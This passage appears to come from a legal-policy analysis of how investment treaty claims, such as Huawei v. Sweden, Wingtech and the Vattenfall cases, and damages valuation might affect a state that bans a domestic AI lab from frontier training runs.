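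A domestic ruling of this kind could help S even if S brought no treaty claim. If a court in H ordered the state to pay L $10bn, and investors valued L $10bn higher as a result, S's 5% stake would be worth $500m more. S's loss would then fall from $3.5bn to $3bn. A tribunal would have to take this into account to avoid compensating S twice.

### The Moorburg coal plant

Vattenfall had used the Energy Charter Treaty against Germany once before, and that time the government made concessions on regulation rather than money. The dispute concerned a coal-fired power station at Moorburg in Hamburg, which was to cost €2.6bn and take cooling water from the river Elbe.

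Hamburg provisionally approved the project in 2007. In September 2008 it issued the final water permit, with strict conditions on how the plant could use the Elbe. IISD's *Background paper on Vattenfall v. Germany arbitration* reports that Hamburg considered the conditions necessary under EU water law and consistent with its rules for other industries on the river. Vattenfall said that they went beyond what it had agreed with the city and made the plant uneconomic. In 2009 it brought a claim for at least €1.4bn, according to the Bundestag's *Klage des Energiekonzerns Vattenfall gegen die Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2010).

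The two sides settled in August 2010, and the tribunal turned their agreement into an award on 11 March 2011, by coincidence the day of the Fukushima disaster. ICSID's *Award* (2011) contains the text. The treaty claim would end once Hamburg had issued a modified water permit and released Vattenfall from earlier promises to build pipelines to heat nearby districts and a cooler for the water it returned to the river. Germany did not admit wrongdoing, and the agreement did not require it to pay compensation.

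The Hamburg settlement is better evidence of a treaty claim's influence than the nuclear agreement, because it made the new permit a condition for ending the arbitration. But Vattenfall had also challenged the old permit in Hamburg's higher administrative court, and the settlement ended that case too. The city might have eased the permit's requirements because it expected to lose in that court.

The concessions did not end Germany's legal problems. *Vattenfall vs. Germany I*, on a campaign website opposing investor-state arbitration, notes that the plant began operating in 2014 and that the EU's highest court ruled against Germany in 2017. Germany had authorised the plant without properly establishing that its water use would not harm protected fish. Vattenfall closed the plant a few years later, after winning compensation in a government auction for companies willing to give up coal power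 early.

H could be in a similar position. The cheapest way to settle with S might be to let L resume some large training runs, but the treaty that founded the joint project might forbid this. If so, H would be satisfying one treaty partner by breaking its promise to several others. It might also have to offer the same terms to every other excluded lab.

### Payments and threats in other industries

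Britain paid a Chinese company to leave a sensitive project, and no treaty claim is known to have followed. China General Nuclear (CGN), which the Chinese state controls, held a 20% stake in the development of Sizewell C, a planned nuclear power station in Suffolk. As relations with China worsened, the British government decided it no longer wanted CGN involved. In 2022 it took over CGN's stake, and CGN received about £100m to leave.

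The older treaty between Britain and China offers arbitration only over the amount of compensation for an expropriation, so CGN could not make a strong threat. But CGN still owned about a third of Hinkley Point C, another nuclear station under construction, so Britain had reason to avoid a bitter dispute with it. CGN also gave up a stake in return for the payment. H would be in a comparable position if it bought S's shares in L. That could be a solution if the real concern was S's nationality, but it would make less sense if the concern was L's training runs.

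In Colombia, Uber got a favourable result after sending the government only a letter, but the letter probably did not cause it. In December 2019 a regulator ordered the American company to stop offering rides through its app, after a taxi business complained of unfair competition. Uber wrote to the government later that month that the order breached the trade agreement between Colombia and the United States. It left the country at the end of January 2020 and returned three weeks later with a new arrangement, under which customers rented a car together with its driver.

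In June 2020 a court in Bogotá overturned the order because the taxi business had sued too late. Uber did not go on to arbitration. The letter might have made the government more willing to tolerate the new arrangement, but a time limit in Colombian law is enough to explain the court's decision. The treaty had little to do with Uber's victory, though someone who looked only at the threat and the result could easily think otherwise.

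A Danish case shows that a company may not need a treaty to win compensation, even when the state acts on security grounds. TDC NET, which runs much of Denmark's telecommunications network, had to replace equipment from the Chinese company Huawei after a 2023 order from the country's Centre for Cyber Security. The centre can prohibit supply agreements that threaten the security of the state, under an act published in Retsinformation, Denmark's official database of laws. TDC NET argued that the order was an expropriation and asked the state to pay its costs, as doi.dk's *TDC wants compensation for replacing equipment* (2026) reported before the trial. In June 2026 the Eastern High Court awarded it compensation.

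The judgment applied Danish law, so an investment tribunal would not have to follow it. It still helps S, because the court ordered compensation for a measure the state took to protect its security. L would have a similar argument if H made it remove or dismantle chips it had already bought. But TDC NET could show what it cost to replace particular equipment. A ban on future training runs would leave L's chips in place, so L would have no such cost to show.

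The Vattenfall settlements alone give an exaggerated idea of how often governments pay, because investors can also gain nothing from their claims. The German companies RWE and Uniper brought claims against the Netherlands under the Energy Charter Treaty after the Dutch government decided to end coal power by 2030. At the Netherlands' request, German courts declared the arbitrations inadmissible because both sides were from the EU. IISD's *High-profile coal phase-out intra-EU arbitration discontinued* reports that RWE then dropped its case, as Uniper had already done. The Dutch phase-out law stayed in force.

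### Whether threatened claims deter regulation

An investor might gain most from a claim if the threat of it stops a government from acting at all. Critics of investment treaties call this regulatory chill. It is hard to measure because a law that ministers quietly abandon leaves little evidence, and they may have abandoned it for other reasons.

New Zealand is one of the clearest examples, because its ministers said openly what they were waiting for. In February 2013 the government announced that it would require plain packaging for cigarettes, but would first wait for the outcome of the legal challenges to Australia's law. Parliament gave the bill its first reading a year later but did not pass it until September 2016, nine months after Philip Morris had lost its treaty case against Australia. The rules took effect in March 2018.

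New Zealand passed its law more than three and a half years after announcing it. Philip Morris's investment case against Australia was one cause of the delay, and another was the challenge that several countries had brought against Australia's law at the World Trade Organization. However, New Zealand did not wait for the trade ruling, which came in 2018. This suggests that the investment case mattered a good deal. Britain and Ireland were less cautious, and both approved plain packaging in March 2015, while Philip Morris was still pursuing Australia and Uruguay.

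Moehlecke (2020), in *The Chilling Effect of International Investment Disputes*, looked for the same pattern across many countries. She compared the spread of the kinds of tobacco rule that Philip Morris had challenged with the spread of other tobacco rules. If governments were losing interest in tobacco control, both should have slowed. She found that the disputes discouraged other governments from adopting the challenged kinds of rule, but not from regulating tobacco in general. Governments seem to have been waiting to learn whether a particular measure was legally safe.

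*Investment Treaties and the Internal Vetting of Regulatory Proposals* (Van Harten and Scott, 2016) reports evidence of a less visible effect. It draws on interviews with about 50 current and former officials in Canada, most of them in Ontario, and finds that ministries had changed how they examined new proposals to take account of trade and investment obligations, including the risk of claims. The interviews show that lawyers had a say in policy, but not how many proposals they stopped. Some of those proposals may have been discriminatory or badly designed, in which case the treaties were working as intended.

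Other research has found little or no chilling effect. Côté (2014), in *A Chilling Effect?*, examined health, safety and environmental regulation and found no observable evidence that investment treaties had held it back. Her survey of Canadian regulators suggested that many knew little about the treaties, so the risk of a claim was unlikely to deter them. Berge and Berger (2021), in *Do Investor-State Dispute Settlement Cases Influence Domestic Environmental Regulation?*, found that states with more capable bureaucracies were more likely to hold back on environmental regulation in response to claims. This may explain why studies have reached different results.

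If that is right, a joint AI project might be unusually exposed to such threats. Its likely members have capable governments with specialist treaty lawyers, and a ban on frontier training would go through months of legal review. Potential claims would also be much larger than the $22.3m that Philip Morris claimed from Uruguay. But ministers who believed that private training runs could cause a catastrophe would have a far stronger reason to accept the legal risk than ministers regulating cigarette packaging.

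The tobacco research suggests that S's threat would be most effective before anyone had tested a training ban in arbitration. A claim against H might lead other members of the project to postpone their own bans until they saw the result, even if S eventually lost. The cigarette business changed little in the three and a half years that New Zealand waited, but private labs outside H could train several new generations of models in that time.

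## Pending technology claims: Huawei, Wingtech, Hikvision and the Coupang shareholders

Four current disputes are closer to AI in subject than disputes over cigarettes or reactors. In each, foreign investors accuse a government of shutting a technology business out of a market, taking away their control of it or reducing its value. Only Huawei's case against Sweden is known to have reached a tribunal. The other investors have announced a claim or given notice of one, and giving notice does not oblige them to pursue it.

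| Dispute | Treaty | Sum | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei v. Sweden | China–Sweden BIT of 1982, amended in 2004 | SEK 5.2bn (about €520m) in lost revenue to 2025, with more to follow | Hearing in late 2024, final filings due in June 2025 |
| Wingtech v. Netherlands | Probably the China–Netherlands BIT of 2001 | About $8bn | Plan to start arbitration, reported in May 2026 |
| Hikvision v. Canada | Canada–China investment treaty, in force since 2014 | None given | Notice of a planned claim |
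| Coupang investors v. South Korea | US–Korea trade agreement | Billions of dollars, with no exact figure | Notice of intent |

### Huawei v. Sweden

In October 2020 the Swedish telecoms regulator, PTS, let four mobile operators bid for 5G frequencies on condition that they kept the Chinese suppliers Huawei and ZTE out of the central functions of their new networks. Where those functions relied on older equipment, the operators had to remove any Huawei or ZTE products by 1 January 2025. PTS acted on advice from the Security Police and the armed forces. The licences last until the end of 2045.

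Sweden regulated Huawei's customers rather than Huawei itself, and those customers then had to buy elsewhere. A joint AI project might work the same way, since the MAGIC proposal would have states order cloud-computing companies to block large training runs. If the tribunal holds Sweden responsible for Huawei's lost sales, H could not avoid a claim from S by regulating L's suppliers instead of L.

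Huawei filed its case with ICSID in January 2022. Its *Request for Arbitration* (2022) accuses Sweden of expropriation, unfair treatment and discrimination in favour of Swedish companies. The treaty between China and Sweden has no national treatment clause, so Huawei relies on the treaty's most-favoured-nation clause to invoke the one in Sweden's treaty with Hong Kong. Huawei estimates it will lose SEK 5.2bn in revenue from 2021 to 2025 and expects the total to be considerably larger, because the licences run for 25 years. Revenue overstates the loss, though, since Huawei would have had to pay for making and installing the equipment.

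Some of Huawei's best evidence concerns procedure. In May 2020 PTS told the operators that the security authorities had not excluded any supplier. One operator wrote that the authorities had confirmed this as late as 3 September. On 30 September the authorities recommended excluding Huawei. The operators had four days to comment on the reports, and Huawei says that nobody showed it the reports or asked for its views. Sweden could reply that security agencies may change their minds and can hardly share intelligence with the company they suspect.

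The evidence that Sweden wanted to help its own industry is weaker. Huawei says the decision effectively gave its Swedish rival Ericsson a monopoly, but in the announcement it cites, two operators chose both Ericsson and Nokia, a Finnish company. Ericsson's chief executive also publicly criticised the decision.

Sweden asked the tribunal in February 2023 to decide two objections before it heard the rest of the case. The first was that the treaty does not protect investments that Chinese investors hold indirectly, and that Huawei owns its Swedish company through a Dutch one. The second was that Huawei never had a right to supply 5G networks. The tribunal refused to split the case in ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 3* (2023). It saw nothing in the treaty's wording that appeared to limit protection to a particular ownership structure. It thought the second objection would require it to examine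 Huawei's contracts and Swedish telecoms law, which it would have to do anyway to decide the merits. The tribunal said it was not assessing whether either objection was correct, so Sweden can still win on both.

The second objection matters most to S, because H would similarly argue that L never had a right to train frontier models. Huawei answers that its Swedish company had signed long-term contracts with operators, including for 5G, and that the ban stopped it from performing them. The contracts were not yet in evidence when the tribunal made its order. If the tribunal accepts this argument, S could point to any contracts in which L had promised customers its next model. Huawei also claims for its exclusion from future 6G and 7G networks. A ruling on that claim would be useful to both S and H, since most of S's loss concerns models that L has not yet trained.

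The tribunal heard the case in London from 25 November to 5 December 2024, less than a month before the deadline for removing the older equipment. ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) then allowed each side up to 135,000 words of further argument, with the last filings on costs due in June 2025. No award appears to have been made public by December 2026, more than six years after the ban. ICSID can publish the full award only if both sides consent, so other investors might learn who won before they can read all the reasons.

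### Wingtech v. Netherlands

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips, many of them for cars. In late September 2025 the Dutch economy minister invoked an emergency law from 1952 to limit Wingtech's influence over Nexperia. The government said it wanted to stop technology and production capacity from moving to China. Members of Nexperia's board also went to the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for company disputes, because they suspected a conflict of interest. The court soon suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and took control of the company away from Wingtech. China responded by temporarily blocking exports from a Nexperia factory on its territory.

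The minister suspended his order in November, about seven weeks after issuing it, but Wingtech did not regain control. A year later the court imposed new restrictions on its dealings with Nexperia, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

IO+'s *Chip dispute escalates* (2026) reported in May that Wingtech intends to start arbitration against the Netherlands and claim about $8bn. It is not clear whether Wingtech has done so. Press reports do not set out its legal grounds in detail, but expropriation and unfair treatment are the obvious ones. The sum looks high compared with the nearly 9bn yuan (roughly $1.3bn) that Wingtech wrote off on its stake in Nexperia, but a write-off follows accounting rules and may not show what the stake would have been worth to a buyer.

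#### Who caused the loss

Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference* reports that the Dutch lawyer Onno Hennis doubts Wingtech would recover the full amount. He cites the high bar for expropriation and the timing of the court's orders. The Enterprise Chamber acted almost immediately after the minister, so the Netherlands can argue that the court caused most of the damage.

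International law makes a state responsible for its courts as well as its ministers, so that argument would not take the loss outside the treaty, but it would make the claim harder to win. Tribunals rarely find a breach in a domestic court's decision unless the proceedings were seriously unfair, and they usually expect the investor to have appealed first. The Enterprise Chamber also had its own reason to act, a suspected conflict of interest, which would have been a problem whatever the owner's nationality. Wingtech would probably have to show that the minister's intervention had influenced the court, or separate the losses of those first seven weeks from the rest.

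S would face the same difficulty if other events harmed L at the same time as the ban. For example, if a foreign chipmaker stopped supplying L that month, or a rival released a much better model, H would say that part of the $70bn fall in L's value had nothing to do with the ban.

#### The lawsuits in China and the Netherlands

Wingtech has also sued in Dongguan, in southern China, for 8bn yuan (a little over $1bn), a figure easily confused with the $8bn treaty claim. Techzine's *Wingtech sues Nexperia for €1 billion* explains that Wingtech is using China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which lets companies challenge discriminatory foreign measures in Chinese courts. Zhang (2026), in the Chinese state media report *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*, says the defendants include Nexperia, which Wingtech accuses of carrying out or helping to enforce the Dutch restrictions.

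Nexperia has in turn started proceedings in Amsterdam against Wingtech, Zhang Xuezheng and two Nexperia companies in China. It is seeking $2bn and alleges that they broke internal agreements and built a separate, competing supply chain. Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026) reports that Wingtech rejects the allegations and said in early November that it had not been formally served with the claim. A Dutch court has also granted Nexperia an injunction protecting its intellectual property in the EU, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

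The Dongguan case suggests another risk for a joint project. If T had a law like China's, S might sue R in T's courts for helping to enforce H's ban, and try to collect from any assets R had there. S would not need an investment treaty for that. Before joining the project, R might therefore want H to promise compensation for such lawsuits.

### Hikvision v. Canada

Hikvision, a Chinese maker of security cameras, opened a Canadian subsidiary in 2015. On 27 June 2025 Canada ordered the subsidiary to stop operating immediately and to close permanently within 120 days. The order also barred it from selling its remaining products to anyone doing business in Canada. Canadians could still buy Hikvision cameras from other sellers.

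The Federal Court's *Public Order and Reasons* (2025) sets out why the government thought more Hikvision cameras in Canada would increase the risk of espionage. A Chinese state body indirectly held 41% of the votes in Hikvision, and Chinese law can compel companies to help the intelligence services. Hikvision replied that it had no access to its customers' devices or data, and that no foreign government had ever asked its Canadian subsidiary for any.

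In September 2025 the court refused to suspend the order while Hikvision challenged it, without deciding whether the order was lawful. The judge accepted that Hikvision had raised a serious issue and would suffer irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the security risk. Hikvision's nine-year delay in notifying the government of its business also counted against it. If Hikvision had notified the government in 2015, the government would have had only 45 days to begin a security review, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Hikvision challenges government's national security order*.

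Hikvision has given notice that it intends to bring a claim under the Canada-China investment treaty, a company spokesperson said in a news report carried by KRRO, an American radio station. The report does not state the amount claimed or the legal grounds, and there seems to be no public record of ICSID or any other institution registering a case.

The treaty may stop the claim because it excludes certain decisions under the Investment Canada Act from investor arbitration, as Mondaq's *Legal considerations regarding the renewed Canada-China relationship for cross-border investors* notes. Canada used that act to close the subsidiary. Hikvision could argue that closing a ten-year-old business is different from deciding whether to admit a new one. But the order followed a security review of the investment, and the two states probably wanted to keep such decisions away from arbitrators. The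 treaty also has an exception for essential security.

H could not rely on a similar exclusion against S. The Investment Canada Act is for reviewing foreign investments, whereas H's ban would apply to L even if every shareholder were a citizen of H.

Canada later accepted a milder solution for TikTok, another Chinese-owned company. It had ordered TikTok's Canadian business to close in November 2024, also on security grounds. The Federal Court set that order aside in January 2026 with both sides' agreement, as Mondaq's *More Time On The Clock For TikTok* reports. In March the government let the business stay in return for legally binding undertakings, according to the Government of Canada's *National security decisions*. Hikvision could cite this as evidence that Canada had alternatives to closure, although the risks from a camera maker and a video app may differ. TikTok got its result through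 a domestic court and a new review, without any known treaty claim.

### The Coupang shareholders v. South Korea

Coupang, the American online retailer, makes more than 90% of its sales in South Korea. In November 2025 it disclosed a large data breach, and several South Korean authorities began investigating. In January 2026 two American investment firms with minority stakes in Coupang, Greenoaks and Altimeter, notified South Korea that they intended to bring claims under the US–Korea trade agreement.

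Greenoaks alleges that the government mobilised more than a dozen agencies against Coupang, many of which had nothing to do with data security. It says officials repeatedly raided the company, blocked unrelated business deals and pressed the national pension fund to sell its Coupang shares. It believes the government was trying to help Korean and Chinese competitors.

The investors say the measures breached several obligations, including fair and equitable treatment, and cost them billions of dollars, according to KBS World's *Justice Ministry*. South Korea's justice ministry said a notice of intent is not a formal filing and that the investors could begin arbitration only after 90 days. That period ended in April 2026, but it is unclear whether they have filed.

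South Korea denies singling out foreigners. Lee (2026) reports in *Coupang dispute raises stakes in Korea's $350 bil. US investment talks* that the head of the country's competition authority said the agency would enforce the law regardless of nationality. A Seoul court let the authority go ahead with an inspection that Coupang had resisted.

It would be hard to work out how much of the investors' loss the government caused. Coupang's shares fell by 50.7% between its disclosure of the breach and late September 2026, according to *Coupang's Korean dominance* (Lee, 2026). The breach itself and poor results probably caused some of that fall. A record fine of 624.7bn won came only in June, months after the notice. Coupang has since brought two lawsuits in South Korea over about $463m in fines, The News International's *Coupang files lawsuits to contest record $462 million South Korean data breach*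 (2026) reports. If it wins, its shareholders will have a smaller loss to claim.

#### A claim without the company

Coupang says it has nothing to do with its investors' claim, according to KBS World's *Coupang Says It's Uninvolved in US ISDS Claim*. Coupang might have had a simpler claim of its own, because it is an American company that owns the business in South Korea. Greenoaks and Altimeter own shares in the American parent, so South Korea could argue that their investment is in the United States and that any loss belongs to Coupang. The United States has made the second argument about minority shareholders under its own agreements.

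S would have a somewhat easier case because L is a company in H, but it would have the same problem if L's parent were in T or a third country. The American fund that won the *Mason* case under the same agreement had owned shares directly in a South Korean company.

#### The request for trade measures

When they gave notice, the two firms also petitioned the US Trade Representative to investigate South Korea under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which can lead to tariffs. Lee (2026) reports in *Coupang issue becomes bellwether for Korea's treatment of US firms* that the dispute has since complicated talks about South Korea's plan to invest $350bn in the United States. Lee also reports the view of Tami Overby, a former head of the American Chamber of Commerce in Korea, that Washington increasingly sees Coupang as a test of how South Korea treats successful American companies.

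The threat of tariffs could give the investors more leverage than the treaty does. S could likewise ask T to threaten tariffs on H's exports. T would have more reason to agree if it had been excluded from the joint project and resented that.

### What filings can show before a ruling

Until a tribunal decides, a filing is fairly reliable on matters the other side can easily check, such as the treaty, the dates and the text of official decisions, which is why Huawei's long quotations from PTS are useful. Filings are much less reliable on why a government acted or how much the investor lost as a result.

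A joint government investigation found that the Coupang breach affected more than 33 million customer accounts, while Greenoaks says the attacker kept data from only about 3,000. Both figures could be right, because they measure different things. But someone who had read only the first would be much less likely to think the government overreacted than someone who had read only the second.

In security cases the government's best evidence may also be secret. The public can read Huawei's complaint that Sweden never identified a specific threat but cannot see any intelligence behind the decision, though the tribunal may have seen more.

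A growing number of notices would show that investors and their lawyers see treaties as useful in technology disputes, but not that the claims are strong. An investor can announce a claim before anybody has tested it, and even ICSID registration involves only a preliminary check.

### Comparison with the example case

| Dispute | National security reason | Suspicion of the investor's nationality | What the investor lost | Domestic rivals | Claimant's position |
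|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Yes | Yes | 5G sales and some older business | Ericsson could still supply | Parent company |
| Wingtech | Protection of technology and supplies | Yes | Control of Nexperia | No obvious favourite | Parent company |
| Hikvision | Yes | Yes | Its whole Canadian subsidiary | No obvious favourite | Parent company |
| Coupang investors | No, mainly data protection and competition | Investors allege bias, regulators deny it | Share value | Investors allege favouritism | Minority shareholders |
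| S in the example case | Yes, danger from L's own research | No | 70% of its shares' value | H admits R and excludes L | Minority shareholder |

Nationality is the most important difference. Sweden, the Netherlands and Canada acted at least partly because they distrusted a company's links to China. That distrust helps the investors show discrimination, but the governments also base their security defence on it. H has no complaint about S or T. It restricted a domestic lab because of what the lab's models might do, and one of the lab's shareholders happened to be foreign.

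The awards may therefore be less useful to S and H than their subject matter suggests. If Sweden wins because a state may refuse equipment from a country it considers hostile, H would still have to prove that L's research was dangerous. If Huawei wins because Sweden named two Chinese companies, S would still have to explain how a ban on a domestic lab discriminated against foreigners. S would gain more from a ruling that Huawei's contracts for future networks deserved protection, or that Sweden should have given Huawei a hearing.

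Wingtech and Hikvision have better expropriation arguments than S does. Wingtech lost control of a company it owned, and Hikvision had to close an entire subsidiary. L's managers still run L, and S never controlled it. The Coupang investors are closer to S's position, because they own small stakes in a company that still operates.

S, though, has better evidence than any of the four about the treatment of domestic rivals. Ericsson publicly opposed the decision that benefited it, and the Coupang investors have to infer favouritism from the number of raids and audits. H openly treated R and L differently, so the only dispute would be over H's reasons and S's right to complain as a shareholder.

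A joint project could still produce a dispute much more like Huawei's. Its members might worry about foreign influence and admit a lab only if certain shareholders sold their stakes. The United States similarly passed a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, gave up control. In January 2026, the press reported that ByteDance had agreed to an American-majority joint venture. If H told L that it could join once S sold its shares, S could argue directly that H had discriminated against it as a foreigner. H would then need to show why S was a security risk, and S's loss would depend largely on the price it got for its shares.

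## How much an investor could recover, and whether the state would pay

Wingtech has announced a claim of about $8bn, but most investors who bring treaty claims do not win, and those who do usually receive a fraction of what they asked for.

### How often investors win, and how much

According to UNCTAD, states won 38% of the known treaty cases that had ended by 2025, and investors won money in 29%. The parties settled 17%, and 13% were discontinued. In the remaining 3%, the tribunal found a breach but awarded nothing, as in *Eco Oro*.

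UNCTAD's *Recent trends in investor–State arbitration cases* (2025) compares the sums that investors claimed and won between 2015 and 2024:

| | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed | $981.8m | $162.4m |
| Awarded to winners, before interest | $233.9m | $40m |

A few very large cases make the averages much higher than the medians, even though UNCTAD left out the largest, a $200bn claim against Australia. On average, investors who won received about 25% of what they claimed.

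ICSID tribunals have awarded no damages in 55% of the cases they have decided. HSF Kramer reports that the share rose to 70% in the year to June 2026. The rise could be chance, because ICSID tribunals decide few cases in a year. Of the eleven awards that included damages that year, only three gave the investor more than half of its claim.

These figures give S an expected recovery of about $250m, or 7% of its loss (a 29% chance of winning a quarter of $3.5bn), but they are a poor forecast because the cases that reach an award are not a random sample of disputes. A state that expects to lose has good reason to settle, so some of the strongest claims never produce an award. Settlement terms usually stay confidential, and even published ones can be hard to interpret, as the German utilities' agreement shows. Investors also drop weak claims or never file them, and 12% of the new ICSID cases disclosed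 outside funders, who presumably avoid hopeless claims. However, a claim for billions can be worth filing even if it will probably fail.

The 25% figure can mislead too, because claimants choose how much to ask for. An investor that doubles its claim but receives the same award halves the percentage it recovers. A single policy can also distort the totals. By the end of 2024, Spain had lost 31 of its 43 concluded renewable-energy cases, and those losses made up about a tenth of all the cases that investors had ever won.

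No investor is known to have won a treaty case against the United States. It has faced around two dozen, mostly from Canadians under NAFTA, and its wins include *Methanex*, *Glamis Gold* and *Apotex*. In 2024 a tribunal dismissed a claim for more than $15bn by the Canadian company TC Energy over a cancelled oil pipeline, because NAFTA had ended before the president revoked the permit. The United States was lucky to win *Loewen* (2003), in which the tribunal called a Mississippi trial against a Canadian funeral company a disgrace but rejected the company's claim because it had reorganised itself as an American business. This record is discouraging for SK Telecom and GIC, although none of these cases was about a state shutting one company out of an industry and admitting its rival.

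### What full compensation means

The basic rule on damages, which lawyers call full reparation, comes from a 1928 judgment about a nitrate factory that Poland had taken from its German owners at Chorzów, in Upper Silesia. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that reparation must, as far as possible, "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act" and restore the situation that would probably have existed without it.

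A tribunal therefore has to compare S's actual position with the position S would be in if H had kept its promises. If H had no right to stop L from training, L would still be worth about $100bn. If H's only fault was choosing R unfairly, S could probably claim only for L's lost chance of a place in the project, as *Eco Oro* suggests.

Treaties usually require a state that lawfully expropriates an investment to pay its fair market value just before the taking. They rarely specify how to calculate compensation for unfair treatment, so tribunals apply the standard of full reparation, and often also use market value if the loss is large and permanent.

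Fair market value is the price a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on if both knew the relevant facts and neither had to trade. In the ICSID case *Bear Creek Mining Corporation v. Republic of Perú* (2017), both sides accepted a definition like this, but their estimates differed by hundreds of millions of dollars because they used different valuation methods.

One method is to look at what buyers have paid for the asset or for similar ones. Another is to add up what the investor has spent (its sunk costs). This is a poor guide to what a buyer would pay, but it requires no forecast.

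The most ambitious method is discounted cash flow (DCF). An expert forecasts how much cash the business will generate each year, then converts each amount into today's money by dividing it by (1 + *r*)ⁿ. Here *n* is the number of years until the cash arrives and *r* is the annual discount rate, which is higher for riskier businesses. At a 10% rate, $10bn expected in five years is worth $6.2bn today, but it is worth $3.3bn at 25%, a rate investors might well demand from a young technology company. Two experts who agree on every forecast for L could therefore value it very differently if they choose different discount rates.

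### Two unbuilt mines

Tethyan Copper, a joint venture between the mining companies Antofagasta and Barrick, explored a huge copper and gold deposit at Reko Diq in Pakistan. The authorities refused it a mining lease in 2011, before it had built anything. It had invested over $220m by then, according to Arab News' *World Bank court orders Pakistan to pay $5.8 billion damages* (2019).

In July 2019 a tribunal awarded Tethyan $4.087bn plus $1.753bn in interest. Allens' *Australian investor wins big at ICSID* (2019) notes that the company had reportedly claimed $11.43bn. Even without interest, the award was about eighteen times what Tethyan had spent. The total was nearly as large as the $6bn loan that the International Monetary Fund had approved for Pakistan that month.

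Before relying on forecasts, the tribunal in *Tethyan Copper Company Pty Limited v. Islamic Republic of Pakistan* (ICSID, 2019) asked whether the mine would have opened and made a profit if Pakistan had kept to the treaty, and whether that profit could be estimated with reasonable confidence. "Fundamental uncertainties" about the first question would rule out a discounted cash flow (DCF) valuation altogether, while weaknesses in the experts' figures might only lead to deductions.

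Tethyan had a detailed feasibility study from before the dispute, and its owners already ran copper and gold mines and were willing to invest much more of their own money. Pakistan's experts criticised many of the company's figures, but they mostly offered no alternatives and did no DCF calculation of their own. H should submit its own figures and DCF calculation, because otherwise the tribunal may have only the investor's model to adjust. A state that denies all liability may not want to do this, since it means putting a price on the loss.

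Tethyan's expert used a variant called modern DCF. CL Expert's *A new paradigm for damage claim valuation* (2020) explains that this method adjusts each year's cash flow for risk and then discounts only for time, rather than using a higher discount rate to reflect risk. For a mine, much of the adjustment can come from the market prices of metals. Valuers have also used the method for internet companies, but L has no equivalent of a metals exchange to show what AI services might sell for in ten years.

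Bear Creek, a Canadian company, planned a silver mine at Santa Ana in southern Peru. In 2011, after large protests, Peru revoked the decree that had allowed the company to acquire the concessions. A tribunal found that this was an unlawful indirect expropriation. According to the case summary *Bear Creek Mining Corporation v. Republic of Peru*, the company had claimed at least $522.2m, including losses on a second project. The tribunal awarded it $18.2m plus interest.

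IISD's *Canadian mining company awarded sunk costs only in compensation for Peruvian expropriation* (2017) reports that all three arbitrators rejected a discounted cash flow (DCF) valuation for a mine at such an early stage. They started from the $21.8m that Bear Creek had spent and deducted the $3.6m spent before it had permission to mine. One of them, Philippe Sands, would have halved the result because he thought the company had contributed to the unrest. H could make a similar argument if L's careless security had helped cause the ban.

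Neither company had built its mine, so the stage of the project does not fully explain why Tethyan won billions and Bear Creek got only its money back. The *Bear Creek* tribunal doubted that local people would ever have accepted the mine. Many permits were missing, and no similar project operated in the area. Tethyan also lacked a final agreement with the government and faced problems with water and security, but its tribunal was convinced the mine would have opened anyway.

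### Valuing a lab that depends on future models

The price of a frontier lab depends largely on systems it has not yet built, so the choice of valuation method could matter even more than it did for the mines. SK Telecom's stake in Anthropic, for example, was worth $3.75bn after the first day of trading, which implies a value of well over $1tn for the whole company.

If a ban cut that price by 70%, the shares would still be worth about $1.1bn, more than five times what SK Telecom paid for them. A tribunal that compensated only for sunk costs would therefore award the company nothing.

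H would argue that forecasts for an AI lab are too speculative. It could use an argument from Bear Creek, which cited research by the accountants PwC to support using DCF for new mines. The argument was that mining is less speculative than "a new tech start-up with an unproven business model".

*Rusoro v. Venezuela* (2016), a case about a gold-mining company, offers a more useful test. The tribunal thought that discounted cash flow (DCF) valuation works if a business meets all or a significant part of a list of criteria. The business should have a financial record, reliable projections (ideally from before the dispute), reasonably certain prices and secure funding. It should also be possible to calculate a sensible discount rate and predict the effects of regulation.

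L would do well on the first two, since it has paying customers and presumably a business plan. It would struggle with most of the others. Prices for AI services can fall quickly, each new model may need billions from investors, and few people could have predicted how governments would regulate training. The *Rusoro* tribunal also wanted experts to check any DCF result against other methods, because small changes in the assumptions can change the value greatly.

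S may not need a forecast, however, because investors have already put a price on L. In *Khan Resources v. Mongolia* (2015), the tribunal found DCF too speculative for a uranium project and relied on earlier offers to buy the mine or shares in the company. The tribunal in *Crystallex v. Venezuela* (2016) used the claimant's share price and a comparison with similar companies. It refused to use sunk costs because they measure past spending rather than the investment's market value.

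Share prices can mislead too. In a private funding round, investors buy a small part of the company, often with a right to get their money back before other shareholders. The headline valuation is calculated as if every other share were worth as much as theirs. A stock-exchange price is better evidence, but H could argue that a boom had inflated it. The *Rusoro* tribunal was wary of forecasts partly because gold had been near a historic peak when Venezuela took the mines. Still, H would have to explain why the fair market value of L's shares was lower than the price people were paying for them.

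Investors in a lab with customers and regularly traded shares therefore have a good case for recovering market value. A lab with researchers and chips but no product is closer to Bear Creek, and its investors might recover only what they invested, unless a recent funding round or takeover offer gave a credible price.

### Calculating S's damages

Depending on the breach and the method, a tribunal could reach very different figures for the same 5% stake:

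| Approach | Calculation | Damages |
|---|---|---|
| Whole fall in market value | $5bn − $1.5bn | $3.5bn |
| Sunk cost less remaining value | $2bn − $1.5bn | $0.5bn |
| Security excuses 60% of the measure | 40% of $3.5bn | $1.4bn |
| A 40% chance that H would have lawfully banned the training anyway | 60% of $3.5bn | $2.1bn |

These are alternatives, so S could not add them together. To win the full $3.5bn, S would have to show that the whole ban broke the treaty and that $100bn was a fair value for L. If the tribunal based the award on sunk costs instead, it would have to deduct the $1.5bn that S's shares are still worth. Otherwise, S would get its money back and keep most of the investment.

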